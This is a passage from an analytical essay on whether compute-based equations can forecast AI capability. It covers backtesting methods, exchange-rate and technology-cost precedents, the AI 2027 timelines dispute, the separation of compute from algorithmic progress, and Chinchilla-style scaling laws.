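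This is a good defence of a model only if its range is stated in advance. If a forecaster sets the range after each failure, no failure can count against the model. Past predictions alone cannot determine the range, since they contain no information about conditions that have not yet occurred. Friedman conceded something close to this when he wrote that a more general theory would help determine where the simpler one was a good enough approximation.

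The reply also works poorly for the Phillips curve. In 1968 the critique of the curve had no better forecasting record. Picchio argues that an opponent could have used Friedman's own essay to dismiss the critique, since the curve had predicted well what it was meant to predict and rival explanations of the curve fitted the same data. A government that dismissed the critique for these reasons would have learned of its mistake only after raising inflation.

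### What would count as predictive success?

To test a forecast fairly, the tester has to work as if the outcome were unknown. This means using the scores as they stood on the forecast date, before any later revision by Epoch AI or METR, and an equation that a forecaster would plausibly have chosen then.

Testing from a single forecast date is not enough, because any method can succeed once by luck. The tester should fit the equation to data up to one date, forecast 6, 12 and 24 months ahead, then move the date forward by a few months and repeat. Recording the error for each forecast length shows how quickly accuracy falls as the forecasts look further ahead.

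The result means little without a simple rival. For exchange rates, the natural rival is a forecast of no change. AI capability scores have risen for years, so no change would be too easy to beat, and a straight trend in time is a fairer opponent. The tester can compare the two with

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the equation / mean squared error of the rival)

A skill score of 0 means the equation did no better than the rival. If the equation's typical error is 3 index points and the rival trend's is 4, the score is 1 − 3²/4², or about 0.44.

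A straight trend is hard to beat. In its linear form, the common equation sets capability equal to k log(A × C) plus a constant. If A and C both grow at constant rates, log(A × C) rises by the same amount each year, so the equation is itself a straight trend in time. Both methods then give identical forecasts, and the skill is exactly 0. The equation can do better only when compute departs from its usual growth rate, or when the test compares models of the same date with different amounts of compute.

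Forecasters should also give intervals, and the tester should score them on width as well as coverage, because a forecaster can capture 80% of outcomes by making the 80% intervals very wide. A standard score for an 80% interval is its width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome misses it, with lower scores better. If the outcome is 160 on the ECI, an interval of 155 to 165 scores 10 and an interval of 145 to 175 scores 30. If the outcome is 167, the narrow interval scores 10 + 10 × 2 = 30 and ties with the wide one. The narrow interval therefore scores better unless the outcome misses it by two points or more.

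Finally, the tester has to count independent cases. Twelve-month forecasts made in January and February share eleven months of events, and models released in the same season share hardware, methods and sometimes training data. If n forecast errors all have a correlation of r with one another, their average is only as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent errors. With 20 models and a correlation of 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or about 1.9.

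A few successful forecasts can't establish much. If a forecaster's 80% intervals contain the outcome only half the time, there is still a one in eight chance that three independent outcomes will all fall inside them. With ten outcomes, the chance is about one in a thousand.

### When exchange-rate models lost to no change

Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff ran the classic test of this kind in 1983. They tested whether several exchange-rate models that had fitted data from the 1970s reasonably well could also forecast. The models explained exchange rates by differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates and, in one version, trade balances.

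They used monthly data from March 1973 to June 1981 for the dollar against the mark, the yen and the pound, and for an average of the dollar against many currencies. They fitted three economic models to the data up to November 1976 and forecast up to twelve months ahead. They then added each later month in turn, refitting the models and making new forecasts each time. They compared these forecasts mainly with those of a random walk, which forecasts that the exchange rate will stay where it is.

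Meese and Rogoff also gave the economic models a large advantage by making conditional forecasts, using the actual later values of money supply, income and interest rates. They did not have to guess these inputs, so bad guesses could not explain any of the models' errors.

The forecast of no change nevertheless did about as well as the economic models or better. For the dollar against the pound twelve months ahead, its typical error was about 10%, compared with about 14% to 15% for the three models. In further work the same year, the two economists chose the models' coefficients from a range that was plausible given theory and earlier studies, instead of estimating them. The models still did not beat the forecast of no change at horizons of up to a year, although some did over longer periods.

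The study is strong evidence that an equation can fit the past well and still give useless forecasts. But it covers only a few exchange rates in one turbulent decade, and these are not independent cases because they all involve the dollar. Currency markets are also unusually hard to forecast because traders act on any predictable change and so remove it, whereas AI capability has no such mechanism. The study is therefore a better guide to how to test an AI equation than to the likely result.

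### Cost trends that did hold up

Results were more encouraging for technology costs. In 2013 Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues collected data on the cost and production of 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronic hardware and energy equipment. For each of a series of past dates, they fitted six proposed laws to the data available up to that date and compared the forecasts with later costs.

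Wright's law, which holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles, gave the best forecasts. A generalised version of Moore's law, which holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as accurate. The square root of the logarithmic error grew roughly linearly with the forecast distance, at a typical rate of 2.5% a year. If we ignore the initial error, the logarithmic error of a 20-year forecast is therefore about four times that of a 10-year forecast.

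This supports the instrumentalist defence for trends that continue. Neither law describes how engineers reduce costs, but both gave usable forecasts in many industries. The evidence is broader than Meese and Rogoff's, though the industries share materials and economic conditions, and technologies with long cost records may be more successful than average.

The two laws performed alike because production had also tended to grow exponentially. Wright's law can be written

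cost = a × x^(−w)

where x is total past production and a and w are constants. If x grows as e^(gt), cost equals a × e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law. Suppose that cost falls by 20% with each doubling of total production, and that total production doubles every three years. Both laws then predict a fall of about 7% a year.

If the factories close, total production stops growing, so Wright's law predicts no further fall in cost. Moore's law still predicts that cost will fall by more than half over the next ten years. A government deciding whether to subsidise production needs to know which law is right, and it cannot learn this from a long record of good forecasts under steady growth. Forecasters who want to know how slower compute growth would affect AI progress have the same problem.

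### Is a flawed model better than none?

Some AI forecasters defend their models without claiming a record of successful prediction. This defense came up in a dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. In June, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long criticism of the scenario's timelines model.

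According to titotal, people should not base important decisions on a model unless it has strong theoretical support or has done well against existing data, and this model met neither condition. Toy models could be useful exercises, but a viral story had made this one look like rigorous research, and titotal had seen people make life decisions because of it. titotal thought they would do better to choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty and would not do serious harm if the forecast was wrong.

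The AI Futures Project replied that it had never asked anyone to trust the model completely. People have to make decisions that depend on when advanced AI will arrive. Without a model they would have to rely on intuition alone, and the project's staff think combining the two is better. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave the example of going to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. Someone who enrols while refusing to estimate when advanced AI will arrive has in effect assumed that it is far off.

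Lifland agreed that plans should be robust, but thought the advice was hard to apply without numbers. Extreme uncertainty could mean an equal chance of advanced AI in each of the next thousand years, or giving some weight to the short timelines of people who run AI companies. These imply very different plans. The AI Futures Project also compared its work to military wargames, which help commanders prepare for an invasion even though nobody expects a real invasion to follow the script. Another writer in the debate added that there may be no robust plan for AI policy, because the best actions for short and long timelines conflict.

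A published model has a clear advantage over private intuition because other people can find its mistakes. After titotal and another critic did so, corrections moved the median date for a "superhuman coder" in one version from August 2027 to November 2029. But anyone who had acted on the first date before the corrections would have relied on a number that its makers later rejected.

This defence is almost the reverse of Friedman's. He argued that a good predictive record makes false assumptions irrelevant. The AI Futures Project has no such record for the arrival of advanced AI, so it has to argue that its assumptions are plausible, and criticism of them challenges the main support for the forecast. The project also claims less than Friedman did, since it says only that the model improves on judgement. That claim doesn't show that effective compute determines capability or that the model's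 dates are accurate.

Even the weaker claim can be false. Suppose a forecaster's intuitive date has a typical error of 5 years, a model's date has a typical error of 10, and the errors are unbiased and independent. The best weighted average gives the model a weight of 20% and has a typical error of about 4.5 years. With equal weights, the typical error is 5.6 years, which is worse than intuition alone. A poor model can therefore help, but only a forecaster who knows roughly how poor it is can give it the right weight. Without a track record nobody knows this, and people may give a model too much weight because it is detailed and has many charts.

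The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because forecasters choose many of a model's parameters by judgement. Combining the model with the forecaster's own estimate can therefore, in effect, count the same intuition twice. In the same example, if the correlation between the errors is 0.5, the best weight for the model is zero.

One way to find out is to score forecasters' estimates from before and after they see a model's output. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive will take years to score, but forecasts of next year's benchmark results would give an answer much sooner.

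## Can the effect of compute be separated from that of algorithms?

AI developers have increased training compute, experimental compute and research staff at the same time, and all three have grown fairly steadily from year to year. The record therefore provides very little evidence about the effect of increasing only one of them. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well, so we cannot tell from the data which one is right.

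A simple regression shows the difficulty. Let Y be the time horizon, C training compute and t the year, and suppose that

log Y = γ log C + δt + constant

Here γ is the effect of compute and δ is the effect of everything else that improves with time. If compute has grown exactly fourfold a year, log C (to base 10) rises by 0.60 each year, so log Y rises by 0.60γ + δ. If Y is a horizon that doubles every seven months, log Y rises by 0.52 a year, so the data show only that 0.60γ + δ = 0.52. They fit perfectly whether compute accounts for all of the growth (γ = 0.86, δ = 0), half of it (γ = 0.43, δ = 0.26) or none of it (γ = 0, δ = 0.52).

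Real compute growth is a little uneven, so a regression can estimate the two effects separately, but only imprecisely. If the correlation between log C and time is 0.99, the standard error of γ is about seven times what it would be with no correlation. The estimate then depends on small departures from the trend, and errors in the compute figures can easily be larger than those departures.

Models can therefore divide credit between computing capacity and labour very differently and still fit their data. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, fitted a Cobb-Douglas function to AI research with an exponent of 0.2 on computing capacity and 0.8 on labour. They took the exponents from the share of value added that American research firms pay to their staff, which is valid only if markets are competitive. The function fitted papers, patents,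 chess ratings and several benchmark measures with an R² between 0.66 and 0.93, in some cases over five decades. Whitfill and colleagues, by contrast, give labour no role in their main model, which also fits its trend.

Comparing models released at about the same time can help separate the two effects, since these models differ in compute but little in date. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) regresses models' error rates on training compute, with separate terms for each developer and each period, and finds that compute is the largest driver of progress at the frontier. But the data on proprietary models are thin, and while the period terms capture algorithmic improvements that all developers share, they don't show why those improvements happened. Developers may have found them by running experiments, which also take compute.

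Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates. Faster hardware may have let researchers try more complex ideas, in which case software progress would be harder without hardware gains.

### The same past with two different futures

The following example is arithmetic with round numbers, not an estimate. Horizons double every 7 months, compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. If the horizon is a power of effective compute, then

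new doubling time = 7 months × ln 12 / ln(new yearly growth factor of effective compute)

Now suppose that compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year, half the rate on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms improve with time alone, efficiency still triples each year, and effective compute grows sixfold. If algorithmic progress is proportional to compute growth, efficiency grows by a factor of only √3, or about 1.7, and effective compute by about 3.5.

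| Yearly compute growth | Doubling time if algorithms improve with time alone | Doubling time if their progress is proportional to compute growth |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4× | 7 months | 7 months |
| 2× | 9.7 months | 14 months |
| None | 16 months | No further progress |

A hundredfold increase in the horizon takes 3.9 years at the old rate of compute growth. At half that rate, it takes 5.4 years if algorithms improve with time alone and 7.8 years if their improvement depends on compute.

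The split between compute and algorithms also matters, but only if algorithms improve independently of compute. If horizons currently double every 7 months and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, halving the growth rate of compute would lengthen the doubling time to 9.7 months. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the doubling time would rise only to 8.6 months. If algorithmic progress is proportional to compute growth, the doubling time would be 14 months whatever the split.

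### From two trends to one proportion

Whitfill and colleagues argue for the proportional case. They start from two simplified descriptions of the data, that METR's time horizon grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025 and that total R&D compute, the sum of training and experimental compute, also grew at a constant rate. The best compute data cover only training, so they estimated OpenAI's total R&D compute over time from its tax filings and Epoch AI's spending estimates. To convert dollars into operations, they had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what the chips cost and how fully it used them. On a logarithmic chart, the resulting line is roughly straight and has nearly the same slope as the line for the time horizon.

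They combine the common equation, Y = F(A × C), with an equation for how algorithms improve:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency, A, rises. E is experimental compute, and k is a constant. A larger λ means extra experiments speed up research more, and a larger β means the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster as A rises. The economist Charles Jones proposed this form in 1995 to explain economic growth, with researchers as the input.

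Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which equals k × E^λ / A^β. If E^λ is growing faster than A^β, the growth rate rises, and if it is growing more slowly, the growth rate falls. It settles where the two keep pace:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

These are growth rates on the logarithmic scale, so if λ/β is 0.79, experimental compute that grows fourfold a year produces threefold algorithmic progress a year, as in the example. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the adjustment has a half-life of months while compute grows this fast. If λ is 1, the half-life is six months when experimental compute quadruples each year and twelve months when it doubles.

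If compute stops growing, the Jones equation predicts that progress will slow gradually. With β equal to 1, efficiency that had been tripling each year would rise 6.5-fold over the next five years, compared with 243-fold if the tripling had continued.

The common equation then gives the growth of the horizon as γ times the combined growth of compute and efficiency, where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when compute rises by 1%. If laboratories always divide R&D compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, this becomes

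growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

R&D compute and the horizon have both grown at constant rates, so γ must have been constant too, which makes F a power law. If F stays a power law, halving the growth rate of R&D compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

The algebra is sound, but the two trends do not distinguish this model from one in which algorithms improve with time alone. Constant compute growth would produce constant horizon growth in that model too. The proportional result comes from the assumption that experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress.

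### The check on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of compute when algorithms stay the same, as their model implies. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models because each family comes in several sizes with nearly the same training methods. They inferred Qwen's horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

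The researchers fitted a single slope to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for those levels (R² = 0.906). The points flattened somewhat at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained its 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter models on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size. They therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss under Hoffmann's scaling law, which raised the R² to 0.949.

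The estimated γ is 0.454, so ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8. This is useful evidence about F over roughly four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two families. It also can't help choose between the columns of the table, because the comparisons held algorithms fixed and so provide no evidence about what makes algorithms improve.

The same slope, γ, gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. Dividing the growth rate of METR's time horizons by γ gives the growth rate of effective compute. Subtracting the growth rate of training compute leaves algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold.

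### How long are the projected delays?

Whitfill and colleagues forecast horizon growth by multiplying OpenAI's expected compute growth by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. They use the company's reported spending plans up to 2030 and hold growth at the 2029–2030 rate after that. They also assume that the number of operations a dollar buys will keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate.

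They project a delay in reaching a one-month horizon of four years at 50% success and seven years at 80% success. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining progress must come after compute growth slows. The 50% horizon is already longer than the 80% horizon, so it gets closer to one month before the slowdown.

The delays are even longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. A curve that allows for this flattening fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and delays a one-week horizon at 50% success by seven years instead of two.

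The model omits shifts of compute between training and experiments, the lag between buying chips and releasing an AI model, and research labour, all of which could change these results. Omitting research labour matters most, because it rules out by assumption a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

In an appendix, the researchers add labour through a Cobb-Douglas function, with an exponent of 0.67 on labour and 0.33 on experimental compute. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, they calculate that halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

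That small difference depends on labour growing slowly. If compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year, and AI agents made effective labour grow tenfold a year from the moment compute growth halved, horizons would grow faster than before under the same equation. If the two exponents were swapped, horizon growth would instead fall by about a fifth. The forecast therefore depends on how far AI labour can make up for slower compute growth.

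### Did compute growth rise after 2024?

Horizon growth sped up after 2024. By several estimates, horizons doubled about every four months instead of every seven, which amounts to eightfold growth a year. In the data of Whitfill and colleagues, horizons and R&D compute had grown at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, R&D compute would also have had to grow about eightfold a year after 2024.

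No public series shows such a rise. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. A single laboratory can outgrow the total by taking a larger share of the chips, but it can't sustain eightfold annual growth that way for long. The OpenAI series was also roughly a straight line until 2025.

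This is weak evidence against strict proportionality. Cunningham and colleagues warn that data on training compute since 2024 are scarce, and the older growth figures mostly describe the period before the change. Laboratories have also changed how they use compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This large departure from fixed proportions could have accelerated progress even if total compute grew no faster than before.

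### Can labour replace experiments?

The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which Fisher, Solow and Kearl gave to their simulated firms, can also describe AI research. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

R = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

R is research effort, E is experimental compute, L is labour and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a fixed amount of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort. For example, when E is 1 and ρ is negative, the term in L shrinks to zero as L grows without limit, so R can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ).

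Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that unlimited AI researchers would speed up progress at most about sixfold if the elasticity of substitution were 0.7 (a ρ of about −0.4), a published estimate for American manufacturing. Estimates from other parts of the economy imply maximum speedups of about 2 to 100 times.

Forethought doubts that these figures apply to AI. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Forethought guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32 or higher. That guess rests partly on a judgement that lower ceilings are implausible.

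Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from AI laboratories themselves. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 yearly observations in all. If a laboratory chooses the cheapest mix of inputs for its research, then

ln(E/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory that can easily replace people with compute will buy much more compute per researcher. This regression gave σ = 2.58, so compute and labour appear to be strong substitutes.

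Their other version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. It replaces experimental compute, E, with the number of such experiments a laboratory can run, E/C, where C is its training compute. This adds ln C to the regression. The resulting estimate was σ = −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

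The two versions give different results because one uses the price of an operation and the other uses the price of a full-scale experiment. The price of an operation fell sharply relative to wages, and laboratories shifted their spending towards compute, as they would if it could replace labour. But training runs grew faster than operations got cheaper. If the price of an operation halves while the largest run grows fourfold, a full-scale experiment costs twice as much. By this second measure, laboratories appear to have spent more on experiments even though these had become more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without them.

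The data are too weak to decide between these accounts. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they set it to one third of training compute for every laboratory and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant and puts training compute on both sides of the second regression. With E = C/3, the estimate of σ is the response of staff numbers to relative prices at a given level of training compute, with the sign reversed. The estimate of −0.10 therefore provides no separate evidence about experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it "could be badly wrong" if the one-third ratio has changed over time.

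The estimate of 2.58 also depends heavily on the data and method. Restricting the data to 2020 onwards reduced it to 1.49, and a different method of pricing compute gave 0.89. At 0.89 the inputs are weak complements instead of substitutes, although Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every test.

Forethought argues independently against the version with near-frontier experiments. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world has enough compute for fewer of these experiments than it did a decade ago. If they were a strict bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did. Researchers may be able to learn enough from smaller runs, though this is harder if a method's value depends on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer.

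### Is AI progress already feeding itself?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a full function for AI research. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human labour. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems do more research, and the research produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

(λ/β) × s × u > 1

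Here s is the number of points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by one, and u is the proportional rise in research effort per ECI point. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%.

They set λ/β to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. They set s to 6.5, so a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 ECI points. The condition then requires u to exceed 1/6.5, which means research effort must rise by more than about 15% for each ECI point. A one-point gain is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

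The estimate of u comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. A fourfold gain spread over those 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

Every number in this calculation is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would give only 4% per point. The survey also appeared with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the productivity gain and the 16 points do not describe the same system. On the other hand, 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect of each extra point has been rising.

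The return to research is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated a return of 0.83 (standard error 0.15) for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records of research effort and results. A return of 0.83 would raise the threshold to about 19%. Epoch AI's central estimates for several other kinds of software were above 1, but each relied on a single average growth rate.

The identification problem also affects the threshold itself. Cunningham and colleagues took s from a regression of ECI scores on compute across models, so it may credit compute with some of the gains from algorithms. The condition can be rewritten to show what matters:

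threshold for u = yearly growth of research effort / ECI points a year from better algorithms

With their values, the threshold is 1.10 / 7.1, or 15%. If better algorithms added 12 points a year instead of 7, the threshold would fall to 9%, the same as the estimate. If research effort had been growing sixfold a year instead of threefold, perhaps because of AI agents, the threshold would rise to 25%. The calculation, which its authors call a "rough back-of-the-envelope calculation", gives no strong reason to believe that AI progress is on either side of the threshold.

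### Experiments that could separate the inputs

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that further analysis of existing data would add little and that researchers should run experiments instead. One proposed experiment would give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each team improves its algorithms. Teams with small budgets should fall behind if progress depends on experimental compute, but do nearly as well as the others if it depends mainly on time and ideas.

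Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, researchers can make progress with cheap experiments. A third proposal is to vary the training data while holding algorithms fixed, and the reverse, to find how much of the measured progress comes from data. The tests of scale are the hardest to arrange because they require frontier-sized training runs, which few organisations can afford.

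Cunningham and colleagues propose varying labour as well as compute, possibly using AI agents instead of extra staff to reduce the cost. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling one input may be too small a change to settle the question. The CES function with equal weights gives these increases in research effort when labour rises and compute stays fixed:

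| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the labour | Ten times the labour |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1.33× | 1.8× |
| 1 | 1.41× | 3.2× |
| 2.58 | 1.47× | 4.6× |

A trial that doubled labour would have to distinguish a 33% gain from a 47% gain, which is difficult because research output is hard to measure. A tenfold increase in labour would make the difference clear, and AI agents might make one affordable. But a short trial could still underestimate how well labour can replace compute, because teams need time to reorganise their work. Forethought points out that in other industries, estimates over longer periods tend to show weaker bottlenecks.

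## How far ahead do scaling laws predict when the training recipe is fixed?

A developer that trains a series of models with one recipe (the same architecture, data and training method) avoids much of this identification problem, because it knows the compute exactly and varies only scale. This is the most favourable case for predicting capability from compute.

### The Chinchilla equation

The standard equation for a fixed recipe is the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, usually called the Chinchilla law:

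L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can fully predict what a writer will put next. The other two terms are the extra loss from limited parameters and limited data. Because the equation adds these terms, a given increase in data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one.

*Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits the equation to 117 training runs on computer code:

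L = 0.2193 + 534.4/N^0.4853 + 76.07/D^0.2983

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the second term is 0.0229 and the third is 0.0643, so the predicted loss is 0.3065.

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so on a fixed budget 1% more tokens means about 1% fewer parameters. In this example, the extra tokens would lower the loss by 0.00019 and the lost parameters would raise it by 0.00011, so the developer should train a smaller model on more data. The best split is where the two effects are equal:

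α × a/N^α = β × b/D^β

If a developer always uses the best split, the loss above the floor, L − E, is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), where C is compute. With the exponents from the original Chinchilla fit, 0.34 and 0.28, the power is −0.154, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss above the floor.

### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues had used a different equation in 2020:

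L = [(N₀/N)^(p/q) + D₀/D]^q

N₀, D₀, p and q are constants estimated from training runs. The outer power, q, makes the benefit of more data depend on the size of the model. The curve fitted the loss over many orders of magnitude. But Kaplan and colleagues also advised putting most extra compute into larger models, which led developers to train several large models, including GPT-3, on too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues later overturned that advice.

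Later researchers traced the disagreement to how the two groups ran and analysed their experiments, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues recount in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). Pearce and Song blamed how the studies counted parameters. Porian and colleagues blamed the treatment of last-layer compute, the length of the learning-rate warmup, and a failure to tune the training settings separately for each model size. These choices matter most in small models.

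Lourie, Cho and colleagues found in their own experiments that tuning mattered far more than how parameters were counted. Six ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable scaling law. But when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they got no usable law. With 64 combinations a law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. They fitted this law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models of 268 million, about eight times the largest fitted size. If data grow in proportion to model size, that is about 60 times the compute.

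### Held-out tests of loss

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, combined the two equations:

L = E + (a/N^α + b/D^β)^k

When k equals 1, this is the Chinchilla law. For any other k, the effects of parameters and data depend on each other, as in Kaplan's version. The researchers tested the equation on Farseer, a grid of 404 training runs from *Predictable Scale* (2025) with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. *Predictable Scale* also proposes its own equation, with nine fitted constants.

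For the main test, they sorted runs into 14 groups, each with a constant ratio of tokens to parameters. They set aside the eight runs with the most compute in each group, 112 in total, and fitted each equation once to the runs with less compute. They also predicted seven larger Farseer runs and three runs of their own, which used about ten times the compute of the largest model in their second grid. The figures below are average errors as a percentage of the loss.

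| Runs to predict | Chinchilla | Farseer equation | Skaling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 112 most expensive runs in their groups | 2.34% | 0.80% | 0.60% |
| 3 larger runs, second grid | 5.17% | 3.98% | 0.70% |
| 7 larger runs, Farseer | 2.46% | 2.43% | 2.31% |

Loss changes slowly with compute, so these small errors in loss correspond to larger errors in compute. If a model has a loss of 2.0 and the floor is 1.7, then with the exponent of 0.154, an error of 0.60% in the loss is equivalent to misjudging compute by a factor of about 1.3, and an error of 2.34% by a factor of nearly 3.

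The 112-run test is also easier than it appears. Videau and colleagues held out the largest runs within each group, so the fit could include runs with similar compute at other ratios. They also chose the form of their equation after studying how loss varied across the Farseer grid. The seven larger runs are a cleaner test because they lie outside that grid, and on those runs their equation's advantage over the Chinchilla law nearly disappeared.

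Seven runs are too few to rank the equations, however. When the researchers fitted them only to low-compute runs along the edges of the grid, which took about a tenth of the compute, Skaling's error on the same seven runs fell to 1.51% and the Chinchilla law's rose to 9.82%. Less information would not normally improve a prediction, so Skaling's improvement is probably partly luck. The Chinchilla law's error is too large to dismiss as luck.

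Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, used the same seven runs to test another equation, which distinguishes new tokens from repeated ones and adds a term for overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data and does worse on new text. The runs used 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the largest run in the main grid. Bryant and Liu's equation had the lowest error and the Farseer equation did about as well, while the Chinchilla law predicted losses that were too high.

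The two studies disagree about the Farseer equation largely because one fitted it better than the other. Videau and colleagues got an average error of 1.73% on runs within the range of the grid, and they acknowledge that they could not find a better fit. Bryant and Liu's version had a typical error of about 0.7% on the tenth of the runs that used the most compute. A poor result for a complicated equation can therefore be due more to the fitting procedure than to the equation.

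Accuracy also varies between data sets. Bryant and Liu held out roughly the tenth of runs that used the most compute in each of five published collections of language models. Their equation's typical errors ranged from 0.5% on Farseer to about 6% on two other collections, one of which includes models trained repeatedly on the same text. The Chinchilla law's errors ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%.

### The unknown floor

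Predictions become much less reliable further from the data because small runs provide little information about E, the floor. In the code study, the Chinchilla equation fitted the 117 runs with an average error of 1.03% and a floor of about 0.22, while the Farseer equation fitted the same runs with an error of 0.82% and a floor of zero.

An invented example shows how quickly such a difference grows. Let C be compute as a multiple of the smallest run, and compare two laws:

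L₁ = 1.5 + 1.5 × C^(−0.12)

L₂ = 3 × C^(−0.0518)

| Compute | L₁, floor of 1.5 | L₂, floor of 0 | Difference |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0% |
| 10 | 2.64 | 2.66 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.36 | 2.36 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 1.86 | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.79 | 1.47 | 18% |

A developer with runs between 1 and 100 could hardly tell the laws apart. Two orders of magnitude beyond that range, their predictions differ by more than the largest average error in the main Skaling tests.

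Videau and colleagues found the same uncertainty in their own results. On the Farseer grid, the estimated loss floor was 0.45 with the Chinchilla equation and 0.03 with theirs. They don't take 0.03 as evidence that loss can fall almost to zero, because no run was large enough for the loss to level off.

This uncertainty can change a practical decision. Lourie, Cho and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer that rescale their internal values at different points. When they fitted a separate floor for each version, the curves crossed beyond the tested sizes, so the version that had done worse was predicted to do better in larger models. The curves did not cross when both versions had the same floor. The researchers preferred the version that did better near the tested sizes and was easier to tune. That seems sensible, but they could not have chosen between the two from the extrapolated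 curves alone.

### Why test scores are harder

Developers usually care about what a model can do, not its loss. Loss improves whenever the model assigns a little more probability to the right token, but many tests give no credit until the whole answer is right. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability. If that probability rises from 80% to 90% to 95%, the share of problems it solves rises from 11% to 35% to 60%. Steady improvement on individual steps can therefore look like a sudden gain on the test.

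Multiple-choice tests add another difficulty because they are often scored by taking the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. If the probability of the right option rises from 20% to 30% while that of a wrong option rises from 25% to 35%, the model still scores zero on that question.

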